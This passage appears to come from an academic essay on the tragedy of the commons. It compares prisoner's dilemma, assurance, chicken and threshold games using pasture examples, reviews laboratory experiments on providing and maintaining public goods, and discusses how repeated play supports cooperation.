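Bovens starts with a three-player prisoner's dilemma, in which overuse is always the better choice, and reverses a single preference to get each of the other games. The middle columns of the table show which choice a player prefers.

| Game | Neither of the others overuses | One of them overuses | Both overuse | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Overuse | Overuse | Overuse | All overuse |
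| Assurance game | Restrain | Overuse | Overuse | All restrain, or all overuse |
| Chicken | Overuse | Overuse | Restrain | Two overuse and one restrains |
| Threshold game | Overuse | Restrain | Overuse | One overuses and two restrain, or all overuse |

In an assurance game, each player prefers to limit their use of the resource if enough others do. The game is also called the stag hunt, after a passage in which Jean-Jacques Rousseau describes men hunting a deer. They can catch it only if every man stays at his post, but a man who sees a hare run past will chase it. A hunter does best to stay if he trusts the others to stay, and to catch a hare if he expects them to leave. Universal restraint and universal overuse are therefore both Nash equilibria, and everyone prefers the first. Nobody gains by overusing the resource when the others limit their use, so the group fails only if its members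 distrust one another.

Scholars disagree about how serious that danger is. The political scientist Michael Taylor (1987), in *The possibility of cooperation*, sees little problem, because neither of two players would expect an equilibrium that both dislike. The legal scholar McAdams (2008), in *Beyond the Prisoner's Dilemma*, is more cautious. He writes that the payoffs alone do not determine which of several equilibria people reach, and that history and culture may influence the outcome. A group with a long record of broken promises could well stay in the bad equilibrium.

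In *Isolation, Assurance and the Social Rate of Discount*, the economist Amartya Sen (1967) distinguished the assurance problem from what he called the isolation paradox, a prisoner's dilemma with many players. In the isolation paradox, each person prefers to defect even when sure that everyone else will cooperate, so an agreement needs enforcement. In the assurance problem, each person will keep the agreement if sure that the others will too.

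Chicken takes its name from two drivers who race towards each other, each hoping that the other will swerve. A player overuses the resource if the others hold back, but holds back if they all overuse it. In equilibrium some people overuse and others hold back. Those who overuse usually do better, so everyone wants to be one of them, and the group fails when too many people keep overusing in the hope that others will hold back.

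In the threshold game, which Bovens calls the voting game, restraint benefits a player only when it decides whether the group reaches its goal. Suppose a proposal has three supporters and needs two votes. A supporter who expects neither or both of the others to vote might as well stay at home. He should vote only if he expects exactly one of them to vote. The political scientist Hugh Ward took a similar example from Jerome K. Jerome's novel *Three Men in a Boat*, in which one man rowing alone would send the boat in circles and a third rower would be unnecessary.

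In this game, cooperation can fail because people misjudge whether the group needs them. In a larger example from Bovens, a proposal has 11 supporters and needs seven votes, so a supporter's vote matters only if exactly six of the other ten turn up. By Taylor's formula, voting pays if the benefit of winning, multiplied by the chance of casting the deciding vote, exceeds the cost of voting. If each of the others has a 60% chance of turning up, the chance of casting the deciding vote is about 25%, so winning has to be worth about four times the cost. Winning has to be worth about 90 times the cost if each has a 90% chance of turning up, and about 27 times if each has a 30% chance. A supporter may therefore stay at home because he is too confident that the proposal will pass or because he has given up hope that it will.

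Which game people are playing often depends on the task. Taylor describes two farmers whose crops depend on the same dykes and ditches. If either can do all the work alone, and would do it rather than let the fields flood, they are playing chicken. If the work takes both of them, they are playing an assurance game. Suppose in that game that the benefit to each is 4 and the effort of working subtracts 2. Each gets 2 if both work and nothing if neither does, while a farmer who works alone ends up with -2. With three farmers and a job that takes two, they are playing a threshold game.

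### One pasture, several games

The quadratic pasture can become different games with the same grass and herders. Suppose two herders share it and each chooses between two herd sizes, the restrained one being 30 animals. Each animal is still worth 120 minus the total number grazing.

| Herd sizes allowed | Overusing alone (T) | Both restraining (R) | Both overusing (P) | Restraining alone (S) | Result |
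|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 or 40 | 2,000 | 1,800 | 1,600 | 1,500 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 30 or 55 | 1,925 | 1,800 | 550 | 1,050 | Chicken |
| 30 or 70 | 1,400 | 1,800 | −1,400 | 600 | Restraint is dominant |

Suppose two herders can each keep 30 or 40 animals. A herder gains 200 by keeping 40 instead of 30 if his neighbour keeps 30, and 100 if his neighbour keeps 40. Overuse is therefore dominant, and both end up with 1,600 instead of 1,800. Overuse is no longer dominant if the choice is between 30 and 55. A herder still gains 125 by keeping 55 if his neighbour keeps 30. But if both keep 55, each animal is worth only 10, and he earns 550 when he could earn 1,050 by cutting back to 30.

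These results follow from one formula. If a herder switches from a smaller herd a to a larger herd b while the others graze O animals between them, he gains

(b − a)(120 − O − a − b)

With two herders and a = 30, the game is a prisoner's dilemma if b is between 30 and 45, and chicken if b is between 45 and 60. If b is above 60, overuse doesn't benefit a herder even when the neighbour restrains. A rule or habit that leaves herders only two choices can therefore put them in a prisoner's dilemma.

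The chicken version has two equilibria in which one herder keeps 30 animals and the other 55. Together they earn 2,975, compared with 3,600 if both keep 30, and the herder with 55 gets almost two-thirds of the 2,975. The payoffs don't determine which herder that will be. Bovens notes that players who can't coordinate may choose at random, and that this leaves the outcome to luck. In this example, random choice is an equilibrium when each herder chooses 55 with a probability of one in five. Both then overuse the pasture one time in 25.

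### A barn as the alternative

Whether a commons is a prisoner's dilemma also depends on what restraint means. Bovens supposes that each herder has one animal and can either graze it on the common or feed it in a barn for a fixed payoff. He argues that this game is not a prisoner's dilemma.

Suppose ten herders each have one animal, and an animal on the pasture is worth 3 − 0.2k when k animals graze there. If all ten use the pasture, each herder earns 1. The outcome depends on whether an animal kept in the barn earns more or less than 1.

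If the barn payoff is 0.5, everyone grazes and gets 1. This is no tragedy, because any other outcome would leave at least one herder in the barn with only 0.5. If the barn payoff is exactly 1, everyone can still graze in equilibrium, and again no other outcome makes every herder better off, though some would benefit if others left. Bovens calls this a degenerate prisoner's dilemma. If the barn payoff is 1.5, the game is chicken. The herders would all be better off in their barns than all on the pasture, but universal grazing is not an equilibrium, because any one of them could raise his payoff from 1 to 1.5 by leaving.

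If the barn is worth 1.5 to each herder, seven herders graze in equilibrium. They earn 1.6 each, and an eighth would reduce that to 1.4. The ten herders earn 15.7 in total, only 0.7 more than if nobody used the pasture. The total would be highest, at 17.8, if four grazed. Three-quarters of what the pasture could have added is lost, although nobody has a dominant strategy. This is close to Gordon's fishery, where boats keep arriving until fishing pays no better than other work.

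The argument depends on restraint taking the herder's animal off the pasture completely. On the linear pasture, restraint doesn't do this, so the game is still a prisoner's dilemma. Bovens offers littering as a better example of the prisoner's dilemma than grazing. However many others litter, each person would rather drop a beer can than carry it home, and every dropped can makes the town less pleasant for everyone.

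### The scramble to overuse

In the 30-or-55 game, a herder who can convince his neighbour that he will keep 55 animals whatever happens earns 1,925, because the neighbour's best response is to keep 30. He might do this by buying the extra cattle early, or by borrowing money that he can repay only with a large herd. Taylor and Ward's 1982 article on public goods centres on this incentive to commit. Taylor later argued that a game with any number of players is chicken if each player has a reason to bind himself to not cooperating, so that some or all of the others will have to cooperate.

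Taylor applies this to a fishery that can support two users but would collapse with three. Once two people have committed to fishing, the third does better to stay out, since his catch would not cover his costs. Each of the three therefore wants to be one of the first two. If all three rush to commit, none can back down, and they destroy the fishery. Taylor sees something similar in whaling after the International Whaling Commission was formed in about 1947. He interprets the conduct of Japan and the Soviet Union as an effort to make other countries withdraw by showing that they themselves would keep hunting, though he admits that this reading is fairly speculative.

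The danger that both herders will overuse may also make them hold back. In the 30-or-55 game, a herder who holds back earns at least 1,050, while one who overuses may earn only 550. If both want to avoid the worst result, both keep 30 and earn 1,800 each. Taylor gives this as one reason to expect more cooperation in chicken than in a prisoner's dilemma played once. He concedes that this cooperation is fragile, because either player would gain by overusing if he knew the other was holding back.

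Taylor and Ward counted the threshold game as a kind of chicken because both reward committing first. Bovens objects that the commitment may not work. If one of three voters announces that he will stay home, the other two face an assurance game, in which each will vote only if he trusts the other to vote. Taylor holds that rational players would choose the better equilibrium, but Bovens doubts that rationality is enough to produce trust.

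The disagreement is partly about names, but Bovens's distinction is useful. In the fishery, the third user has good reason to stay out once he believes that the other two are committed. In a threshold game such as voting, someone who commits to staying at home can lose the benefit he hoped to get for free, because the two remaining voters must also each believe that the other will vote.

### Aristotle, Hume and a well full of water

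Bovens uses the threshold game to interpret three old accounts of shared duties. One is in Aristotle's *Politics*, where he discusses a proposal that citizens share wives and children. Aristotle objects that each man would have a thousand sons and neglect them all, because people tend to neglect a duty they expect someone else to perform. In the same way, he says, many servants in a household are often less useful than a few.

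The second account is a sixteenth-century Indian story in which the emperor Akbar's adviser, Birbar, has a hundred wise men each pour a bucket of milk into an empty well at night. Each man reasons that nobody will notice one bucket of water among ninety-nine of milk, so the well fills with water. In the third, from his *Treatise*, David Hume writes that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow they share, since each sees that the project will fail if he doesn't do his part, but that a thousand people can't, because each looks for an excuse to leave the work to the others.

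In Aristotle and in the Indian story, people fail to contribute because they expect others to do enough. This makes sense in a threshold game, where a player can reasonably expect some people to cooperate and decide not to contribute for that reason. Bovens argues that it doesn't fit a prisoner's dilemma, where nobody has any reason to expect cooperation, or an assurance game, where expecting others to cooperate is a reason to join them.

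This evidence is weaker than it looks. A player in a prisoner's dilemma would defect even if he wrongly expected the others to cooperate, and all hundred wise men were wrong about the milk. Bovens rejects chicken because he expects many people to overuse a depleted common. That is reasonable for grazing, but these stories are about work that people fail to do. Taylor's two farmers are playing chicken, and one of them could easily leave the dykes alone because he expects the other to repair them.

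Hume's remark about numbers supports Bovens better. If a project needs two people and only two are available, neither can shirk without ending it, so they are in an assurance game. If more people are available than the project needs, it becomes a threshold game, and each can hope not to be needed. Bovens says that a prisoner's dilemma would produce defection in a group of any size, but changing the group's size can change whether the game is a prisoner's dilemma. On the linear pasture with total damage of 2, three herders are in a prisoner's dilemma but two are not.

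All three accounts concern the care of something shared, which may be why they fit the threshold game. Taylor easily describes irrigation work as a threshold game but can think of no plausible assumptions that would make his three-user fishery one. But he assumes that a fisher who joins two others will not cover his costs. If that fisher could sell one last profitable catch before the fish disappeared, he might do better to join in than to be the only one to stay out.

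### Runge's case for assurance

Runge proposes a single replacement for the prisoner's dilemma, the assurance game. He starts from Davis and Whinston's result that separable costs give each herder a dominant strategy. He argues that costs on a real range are not separable, so a herder has to base his decision on what he expects the others to do.

Runge's *Common Property Externalities* (1981) states that the tragedy of the commons "is not a prisoners' dilemma". In a prisoner's dilemma, everyone wants to break an agreement to limit use, so someone outside the group has to enforce it. In an assurance game, people want to keep the agreement as long as they expect others to keep it. Runge thinks herders in that situation could protect their pasture with their own rules, without private ownership and with little or no outside enforcement.

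The quadratic pasture satisfies Runge's premise, but a herder there does best to add animals when his neighbour cuts back. In an assurance game, he would do best to cut back too.

Limiting the herders to two herd sizes does not produce an assurance game either, whichever sizes are chosen and however many neighbours there are. In the formula above, the gain from choosing the larger herd always falls as the others graze more animals. A herder who prefers the smaller herd when his neighbours show restraint must therefore prefer it even more strongly when they overgraze. In an assurance game, he would switch to the larger herd when they overgraze.

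Runge's argument therefore has a gap at its last step. He writes as if a prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game once herders consider what others are likely to do, but players also do this in chicken and in a threshold game. To get an assurance game, he has to show that restraint by others makes a herder's own restraint more attractive. If crowding is the only effect, restraint by others makes it less attractive. Taylor finds the same pattern in many ordinary cases where people can choose how much to contribute to a public good. He calls these cases "Chicken-like" because each person contributes less as others contribute more.

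### What would make it an assurance game?

A threshold can make restraint a herder's best choice when his neighbour also shows restraint. Suppose the grass fails if more than 60 animals graze on it, and each animal is then worth only 10 in a quick sale. Two herders can each keep 30 or 40 animals. If both keep 30, they earn 1,800 each. If either keeps 40, the pasture fails, and a herder gets 400 for 40 animals or 300 for 30. Each herder therefore does best to keep 30 if his neighbour keeps 30, and 40 if his neighbour keeps 40.

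Two herders would need very little trust to save this pasture. Restraint has the higher expected payoff as long as each thinks there is more than a one-in-fifteen chance that the other will show restraint too. If there are ten herders, and each can keep six or eight animals, they need much more trust, because one herder who keeps eight is enough to ruin the grass. The chance that all nine neighbours will show restraint still has to exceed one in fifteen. If their decisions are independent, a herder has to be about 74% sure of each neighbour.

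Even then, the result depends on allowing only two herd sizes. If the two herders could keep any number up to 60, one who expected his neighbour to keep 40 could save the grass by keeping 20. He would earn 1,200 instead of 400, and his neighbour would earn 2,400. Each would want to be the first to claim 40 places, as in chicken. The threshold gives them a strong reason to stop at 60 animals in total but doesn't determine how they divide the 60.

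Uncertainty about where the threshold lies can add further equilibria. *Collective Risk-Taking in the Commons* (Bochet, Laurent-Lucchetti and colleagues, 2019) models a resource with two possible thresholds. In this model, cautious equilibria typically exist alongside dangerous ones, so the same group might play safe or gamble that the resource can bear more.

Thresholds are easier to find in the work of maintaining a resource. *Co-ordinated contributions*, from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), applies the assurance game to tasks that need a minimum amount of joint effort. Its examples include controlling pests, preventing erosion on steep slopes and guarding coastal fishing grounds against mechanised boats. A few people watching a long coast may achieve nothing, so each has reason to take part only if enough others will. Taylor finds a mixture of games when such contributions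 can vary in size. A person gives nothing if the others give nothing, starts to give once the others' contributions are close to the minimum, and gives less as those contributions rise further above it.

In *The Innovation of Rules and the Structure of Incentives*, Runge comes close to assuming a threshold in the number of people who support a rule, though the grass itself may have no threshold. He writes that users can move from open access to stable rights only if a large enough coalition is prepared to follow restrictive rules.

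A norm could also turn the pasture into an assurance game. In the 30-or-40 prisoner's dilemma, suppose that a herder who overuses while his neighbour restrains loses standing in the village, and that he values this loss at 250. His payoff from overusing alone falls from 2,000 to 1,750, less than the 1,800 he gets if he restrains too. If nobody blames him for overusing when his neighbour also overuses, he still gets more in that case by overusing (1,600) than by restraining (1,500).

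The blame has to depend on what the neighbour does for this to be an assurance game. If a herder lost 250 whenever he overused the pasture, restraint would be dominant and he would need no assurance. A loss of 150 would make the game chicken, and with a loss of 50 he would still overuse the pasture whatever his neighbour did. Runge expects people who break a group's rules to lose their reputation, which could make his conclusion true in many villages. But that loss depends on how the villagers treat one another, so he can't derive it from the effect of grazing on the pasture.

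He also cites Dasgupta and Heal's remark that each user would gain by holding back if doing so made the others hold back too. Two herders who choose once and at the same time cannot influence each other this way, though they might if they chose again every year.

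## Do people behave differently in the two games?

Laboratory experiments offer some evidence of how people treat one another when they share a resource, because the experimenter sets the money payoffs and watches what the players do. The players in the experiments below could not talk to one another.

### Two laboratory games

In a public good experiment, each player gets some tokens and decides how many to put into a group fund. In a typical version, four players have 20 tokens each. The experimenter multiplies the fund by 1.6 and splits it equally among the four, so each token put in returns 0.4 to every player, while a token kept is worth 1 to its owner. Keeping everything is therefore a dominant strategy, but if all four do this, they earn 20 each instead of the 32 they would earn by giving everything.

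This game is both a four-player prisoner's dilemma and the linear pasture. A player who keeps a token gains 1, and the group loses 1.6, which the four players share, so N is 4 and d is 1.6.

In the most common kind of common-pool experiment, players decide how many tokens to invest in a shared resource. *Bosses and Kings* (Cox, Ostrom and Walker, 2011) explains that the first tokens earn more there than in a private account, but the return on each token falls as the total invested rises. Players split the proceeds in proportion to what they invested. The game is the same as the quadratic pasture model, with tokens in place of animals.

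Other experimenters start with a full fund and let players take tokens out. If every token taken does the same damage, the game has the same structure as the linear pasture, even though the players are withdrawing from a common pool. Experiments on "the commons" can therefore have either structure.

### The same optimum, different equilibria

Maier-Rigaud and Apesteguia, who published the full version of their study in 2006, base their argument on how the players share the proceeds. Everyone gets the same benefit from a public good, whatever they gave, but in a common pool, a player who invests twice as much as another takes out twice as much.

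Maier-Rigaud (2008) proves in *Four Contributions to Experimental Economics* that if kept tokens have a constant value, no choice of numbers makes the public good game identical to a common-pool game with crowding. When two players invest different amounts in the public good game, their earnings differ only because they kept different numbers of tokens. In the common-pool game, the larger investor also gets a larger share of the proceeds. The two games can therefore match only if the pool's total proceeds rise in a straight line with investment, which they don't when there is crowding.

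This argument does not refute Dawes's equivalence. In his model, the herders split the damage equally, whatever the size of their herds, so the pasture has the payoffs of a public good.

The rule for dividing the proceeds can therefore turn one problem into the other. Maier-Rigaud mentions a fishery that Gaspart and Seki studied, where villagers split each day's catch equally. A fisher who stays out an extra hour keeps only a fraction of what he lands, so he may well fish too little.

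In the experiment, each player had 100 tokens and could keep or invest them. Each token kept was worth 1, and a total investment of X returned 6X − X²/80 in both games. Players split the return equally in the public good game and in proportion to their investments in the common-pool game. The group did best in either game if each player invested 50, but the equilibrium investment was below 50 in the public good game and above 50 in the common-pool game.

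| | Public good | Common pool |
|---|---|---|
| Best investment for the group, per player | 50 | 50 |
| Earnings per player at that level | 225 | 225 |
| Equilibrium investment per player | 20 | 80 |
| Earnings per player in equilibrium | 180 | 180 |
| Average investment, rounds 1–10 | 23.3 | 72.2 |
| Average investment, rounds 11–20 | 19.5 | 77.4 |
| Average earnings, all rounds | 179.4 | 189.3 |

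In the common pool, a player's best response is half the difference between 400 and the others' total, just as it is half the difference between 120 and their total on the quadratic pasture. The public good game has no dominant strategy either, because it is not linear. A player gains by contributing only until the total reaches 80, so someone who expects the others to give 80 should give nothing.

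Eight groups of four played each game for 20 rounds. The groups stayed the same, but nobody knew who else was in theirs. After each round, players learned the others' total investment. The instructions described both games as putting tokens into an account, so wording cannot explain the difference in behaviour.

Investments in both games began between the group optimum and the equilibrium, then drifted towards the equilibrium. The published abstract describes the starting point as relatively close to the optimum, but the drift must have been fast, because the average over the first ten rounds was already much nearer to the equilibrium than to the optimum of 50.

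Equilibrium theory predicted individual choices much less well than averages. Only about 20% of players in the common-pool game, and 10% in the public-good game, usually came close to their best response. In both games, a player who expects the others to repeat their last choices should invest less if the others have just invested more. Maier-Rigaud found this negative relation for 19 of the 32 common-pool players and 12 of the 32 public-good players, and neither number differs significantly from half. The averages may have been near the equilibrium because individual departures from it partly cancelled out.

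### The same payoffs, giving or taking

The two games in Bonn had different incentives, so the players may simply have been responding to the payoffs. Other experimenters have kept the payoffs the same and changed only whether people give to a fund or take from it.

The economist Herbert Gintis expected people to cooperate more when taking from a shared fund than when contributing to one. In a passage that Maier-Rigaud quotes, he argued that people tend to stay near the starting point, so they would contribute too little to an empty fund but also take too little from a full one.

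In the experiment by Cox, Ostrom and Walker, groups of four played once. In the public good version, each player had $10, and every dollar contributed became $3 for the group to share equally. In the common-pool version, the group began with $120, and a player could gain $1 by removing $3 from the pool. A group could earn between $40 and $120 in either version. Eight groups played one version and nine played the other. Average group earnings were very similar in the two versions and well above the $40 that a group of purely selfish players would have earned.

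Cox and colleagues then gave one player, whom they called a king, more power. The king moved after the other three, saw the result, and could take everything in the fund. The other three behaved much the same in both versions. On average, each added $15.84 to the public good in one version, counting the tripled value, and left $13.41 of their share in the common pool in the other.

The kings behaved quite differently in the two games. In the public-good version, they took, on balance, $0.63 of what the others had put in. In the common-pool version, they took $18.16 of what the others had left, on top of the $30 that any player was allowed to take.

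Cox and colleagues explain this by what each king saw the others do. When the fund starts empty, the king sees what the others have added, whereas when it starts full, the king sees only what they have removed. The same amount in the fund can therefore seem generous in one game and greedy in the other.

The difference in group earnings was statistically significant, but the evidence is somewhat weaker than the test suggests. The experimenters doubled the number of groups with kings after noticing the gap, and the final figures include the original groups. *Provision versus Appropriation in Symmetric and Asymmetric Social Dilemmas* (Cox, Ostrom and colleagues, 2012), a later version of the study, also found that efficiency was similar in the two games when players had equal power, but lower in the taking game when power was unequal. *Power asymmetry in repeated play of provision and appropriation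 games* (Cox, Sadiraj and Walker, 2024) extended the comparison to repeated rounds.

A larger experiment found a difference even when players had equal power. Gächter, Kölle and Quercia (2017), in *Reciprocity and the Tragedies of Maintaining and Providing the Commons*, used the four-player game described at the start of this section. In the "provision" version, players contributed up to 20 tokens each to an empty fund. In the "maintenance" version, the fund began with 80 tokens and each player could withdraw up to 20. The 704 participants played once, for 27 rounds with changing partners, or for 27 rounds with the same partners.

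| Average tokens in the fund, out of 80 | Provision | Maintenance |
|---|---|---|
| Single play | 32.6 | 23.8 |
| Changing partners, first round | 29.5 | 22.7 |
| Changing partners, all rounds | 8.2 | 7.0 |
| Same partners, first round | 41.3 | 27.7 |
| Same partners, all rounds | 16.9 | 10.6 |

People cooperated less when they had to leave a fund alone than when they had to build one, the opposite of what Gintis expected. This difference lasted when people kept the same partners, but it had nearly vanished by the end when partners changed, because cooperation collapsed in both versions.

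In another experiment, players could pay to reduce one another's earnings after each round. Those in the maintenance version punished low cooperators more heavily, and the average fund was then almost the same size in both versions, at 43.1 tokens for maintenance and 44.1 for provision.

Earlier studies had conflicting results on whether giving or taking produces more cooperation. Cox and colleagues mention one by Sell and Son that found higher efficiency in a common-pool setting. Gächter and colleagues simulated 1,000 experiments by repeatedly sampling their own data, and cooperation was lower in the maintenance version in 70% of them. If that figure is right, about three in ten experiments would fail to find the effect, so results like Cox and colleagues' equal-power comparison are not surprising.

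Gächter, Kölle and Quercia (2022), in *Preferences and Perceptions in Provision and Maintenance Public Goods*, repeated the single-play comparison online with 703 Americans. Participants contributed 52% of their tokens in the provision version and left 39% in the fund in the maintenance version.

All these comparisons of giving and taking used linear payoffs, so they test how people respond to two presentations of the linear pasture. Gächter and colleagues deliberately left out the rivalry that Maier-Rigaud and Apesteguia studied. A herder on a real pasture takes from something that already exists, and his animals also crowd out other people's.

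### Conditional cooperation

Many of these players gave up money they could have kept, and their choices depended on what others did. Economists call this conditional cooperation, a willingness to cooperate if others do. Giving nothing doesn't by itself show whether a player is a free rider who would never give or a conditional cooperator who expects nothing from the others.

To separate the two, Gächter and colleagues had each player fill in a table before the main game, stating how much they would contribute, or withdraw, for every possible average among the other three. One member of each group then had their choice made from their table for real money, so a careless answer could cost them.

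In the provision version, 64% of players were conditional cooperators and 17% were free riders, compared with 42% and 28% in the maintenance version. The remaining players fitted neither description. When the game was played once, the tables and players' expectations of others together predicted the choices of more than 60% of players to within two tokens.

These attitudes can turn a prisoner's dilemma in money into an assurance game in the players' preferences. Suppose each player in the provision game gives all 20 tokens or none, and a player who keeps them feels guilt as bad as losing 7 units of money for each other player who gives.

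| Others who give | Money from giving | Money from keeping | Value of keeping, after guilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 20 | 20 |
| 1 | 16 | 28 | 21 |
| 2 | 24 | 36 | 22 |
| 3 | 32 | 44 | 23 |

A player always earns 12 more by keeping than by giving. Once guilt is taken into account, a player prefers to give if at least two others do and to keep if fewer do. A group of four such players has two equilibria, one in which everybody gives and one in which nobody does. This is Sen's assurance problem, although the monetary payoffs are those of Sen's isolation paradox.

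A modest difference in attitudes could then cause a large difference in how many groups succeed. In this example, three conditional cooperators will keep giving despite one free rider, because each still sees two others giving, but two will not keep giving alongside two free riders. If 64% of people are conditional cooperators and nobody else gives, about 55% of randomly formed groups have at least three. If the share is 42%, only about 20% of groups do.

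Conditional cooperation also helps explain why giving usually declines over repeated rounds. When the same partners met again, players who had given more than the others tended to give less. A few free riders can start this decline, even in a group where most people would prefer that everyone gave.

Contributions do not decline everywhere. Cartwright and Singh (2025), in *Sustained Cooperation in a Public Good Game*, found steady and even rising contributions in Guyana, and note that most of the evidence comes from Europe, North America and Asia. *Group Cooperation Diverges onto Durable Low versus High Paths* (2025) reports public good experiments in 134 Honduran villages, where cooperation settled at a lasting high level in some groups and a low one in others. An assurance game would produce that split if some groups began with more trust than others, but so would an uneven spread of free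 riders, which would call for a different remedy.

### Why would people cooperate less when taking?

To look for motives other than guilt, Gächter and colleagues asked 185 students and 401 online participants to rate the kindness of other players' choices. Participants rated contributing 10 or 20 tokens as kinder than leaving the same number in the fund, and contributing nothing as less kind than withdrawing everything. If people reciprocate kindness, they have less reason to cooperate when others leave tokens in the fund than when others contribute them.

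Some players may just have misunderstood the game. Gächter and colleagues therefore asked 696 students eight extra questions about the incentives and paid them a small amount for each correct answer. Mistakes differed between the two versions, but even after the researchers accounted for this, conditional cooperation was still less common in the maintenance version.

Presentation can have a larger effect than anything in these comparisons. In another of Maier-Rigaud's experiments, pairs of students played a prisoner's dilemma for 20 rounds, with the same payoffs presented in one of three ways. Pairs cooperated 33% of the time when they saw the usual payoff table, and 80% when each player chose between keeping 100 and giving the other player 300. The rate was 66% when the choice was between 150 for each player and 250 for oneself with a loss of 150 for the other. Each condition had only nine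 pairs, but the differences are large.

Whether players understand the game is a bigger concern in the more complex common-pool games. In *Does Information Matter?*, Apesteguia (2001) had twelve groups of six play one for 50 rounds, with only half the groups knowing the formula for their payoffs. Both sets of groups invested similar amounts, on average slightly below the equilibrium, though individual choices varied widely. With so few groups, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference. Players without the formula also saw their returns after each round and could learn from those.

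Even so, average behaviour near the equilibrium is poor evidence that people have worked out the game. This fits the earlier result that three or more herders on the quadratic pasture cannot find the equilibrium by reasoning alone. Small differences between common-pool experiments are also hard to interpret, because players who choose by trial and error may respond little to a change in the rules.

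The stakes in all these experiments were low. Participants in the studies by Gächter and colleagues earned an average of £20.60 in the laboratory and $2.60 online, while a herder may depend on his cattle for a living. In the guilt example, a player gives when two others do because keeping would gain 12 but cause guilt worth 14. If the money were ten times as much and the guilt stayed the same, keeping would be better by at least 99 whatever the others did, and the game would be a prisoner's dilemma again.

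## What does repeated play change?

When herders share a pasture year after year, they can retaliate against a neighbour who overgrazes by overgrazing the next year. Suppose the two herders, who can each keep 30 or 40 animals, make that choice every year, and the grass recovers fully each winter, so the payoffs stay the same. Each earns 1,800 if both restrain themselves and 1,600 if both overuse the pasture. If only one overuses it, he earns 2,000 and the other earns 1,500. If they make the choice only once, this is a prisoner's dilemma, and both overuse the pasture.

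### A known last year

Repetition may not help if both herders know when it will end. Suppose their lease runs for ten years. Neither can reward or punish the other after the tenth year, so both overuse the pasture that year, as they would in a single play. Since they will do this whatever happened before, restraint in the ninth year brings them no benefit in the tenth, and they overuse the pasture in the ninth year too. The same reasoning applies to the eighth year and each earlier year back to the first. Taylor gives this argument and concentrates on games with no known end, which he thinks are closer to most social life.

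Cooperation unravels in this way because a prisoner's dilemma has only one equilibrium, so the herders cannot credibly promise or threaten to act differently in the final year. If they choose between 30 and 55 animals, the game is chicken, which has more than one equilibrium. In the equilibrium where both choose at random, each herder's expected payoff is 1,650.

In a two-year lease, they could plan to restrain themselves in the first year and choose at random in the second. If one of them overuses in the first year, the plan is instead for him to keep 30 animals in the second while his neighbour keeps 55. He would gain 125 by overusing and lose 600 a year later. Both would follow the plan in the second year because each of its arrangements for that year is an equilibrium. A known end therefore rules out restraint in the prisoner's dilemma but not necessarily in chicken.

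### Permanent retaliation

Now suppose the game has no known end. A herder's discount factor, δ, is the weight he gives to next year's payoff relative to this year's. It reflects both his impatience and the chance that the game will stop. If he gives next year's income 95% of the weight of this year's, and thinks there is a 20% chance that one of the herders will have left by then, his discount factor is 0.95 × 0.80 = 0.76.

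Each herder could adopt a simple plan: restrain until either of them overuses, then overuse every year after that. Game theorists call this plan the grim trigger. A herder who faces it earns R every year if he restrains. If he overuses, he earns T once and P in every later year. Restraint pays at least as much if

R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ)

which simplifies to

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

For the two herders, this is 200/400, or 0.5. A herder who overuses the pasture gains 200 at once and loses 200 in every later year. With a discount factor of 0.5, he values those later losses at 100, 50, 25 and so on, which add up to the 200 he gained.

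Tit-for-tat is a milder plan in which a herder restrains in the first year and then copies what his neighbour did the year before. It requires more patience on this pasture because the neighbour can alternate between overuse and restraint, earning 2,000 and 1,500 in turn. Taylor shows that to deter this as well, the discount factor must be at least (T − R)/(R − S), which here is two-thirds.

### From a prisoner's dilemma to an assurance game

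Suppose the discount factor is 0.75 and each herder considers only two plans, permanent retaliation and overusing every year. The first year then counts for a quarter of the weighted average payoff, and all later years together count for three-quarters. An overuser who meets a retaliator gets 2,000 in the first year and 1,600 in each later year, for a weighted average of 1,700. The table gives the first herder's average, then his neighbour's.

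| | Neighbour retaliates | Neighbour always overuses |
|---|---|---|
| Herder retaliates | 1,800, 1,800 | 1,575, 1,700 |
| Herder always overuses | 1,700, 1,575 | 1,600, 1,600 |

Each player does best by matching the other's plan, whether that plan is retaliation or overuse. The yearly game is still a prisoner's dilemma, but the choice between the two plans is an assurance game. Taylor derived the same result with tit-for-tat as the cooperative plan.

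Repetition can thus produce the assurance game that Runge could not get from crowding alone. It also fits his view that herders may need little outside enforcement, because they enforce the agreement themselves by threatening to overgraze. This works even if they feel no guilt and don't care about their standing in the village.

The herders need only a little trust. A herder should choose retaliation if he thinks there is more than a one-in-five chance that his neighbour has chosen it too. That threshold depends on S, the payoff to a lone restrainer, which does not appear in the formula for the discount factor. If S were zero instead of 1,500, the required discount factor would still be 0.5, but at a discount factor of 0.75 he would need to be at least 80% sure of his neighbour.

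### Would they carry out the threat?

Taylor agrees with the economist Martin Shubik that eternal punishment is an "implausible" threat. Permanent retaliation is still credible in the technical sense, though many people deny this on the grounds that it hurts the person who carries it out. Once a herder expects his neighbour to overuse every year, he earns 1,600 by overusing and 1,500 by restraining, so it is in his interest to carry out the threat. Game theorists call the plans a subgame-perfect equilibrium because they are in equilibrium after any history of play, including one in which somebody has broken the agreement.

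Tit-for-tat fails this test. Suppose the discount factor is 0.75 and one herder overuses by mistake. If both then follow tit-for-tat, they take turns overusing, and the herder who retaliates first averages about 1,786. He would average 1,800 by forgiving the mistake, so he would rather not retaliate.

Permanent retaliation is a weak threat mainly because both herders would want to call it off. After one bad year they face 1,600 a year forever, although they could return to 1,800 by agreeing to start again. If they expect to do that, the threat does little to deter either from overusing.

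A different punishment avoids this problem. The herder who overused the pasture keeps 30 animals the next year while his neighbour keeps 40, and then both go back to 30. The neighbour earns 2,000 in the year of punishment, so he has no reason to cancel it. The offender gains 200 from overusing and loses 300 a year later, which deters him if his discount factor is at least two-thirds. If he keeps 40 animals in the punishment year instead, he earns only 100 more that year and still faces the same punishment afterwards, so he does better to accept it immediately.

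One experiment by Embrey and colleagues, described in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016), tested whether people anticipate renegotiation. Pairs worked on a joint project and could exchange non-binding proposals. If they expected to renegotiate harsh punishments, they should have settled for a medium level of effort when the experimenters added that option, but they rarely did. However, players who cooperated used short, forgiving punishments more often in the versions where renegotiation theory called for them.

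### More than two herders

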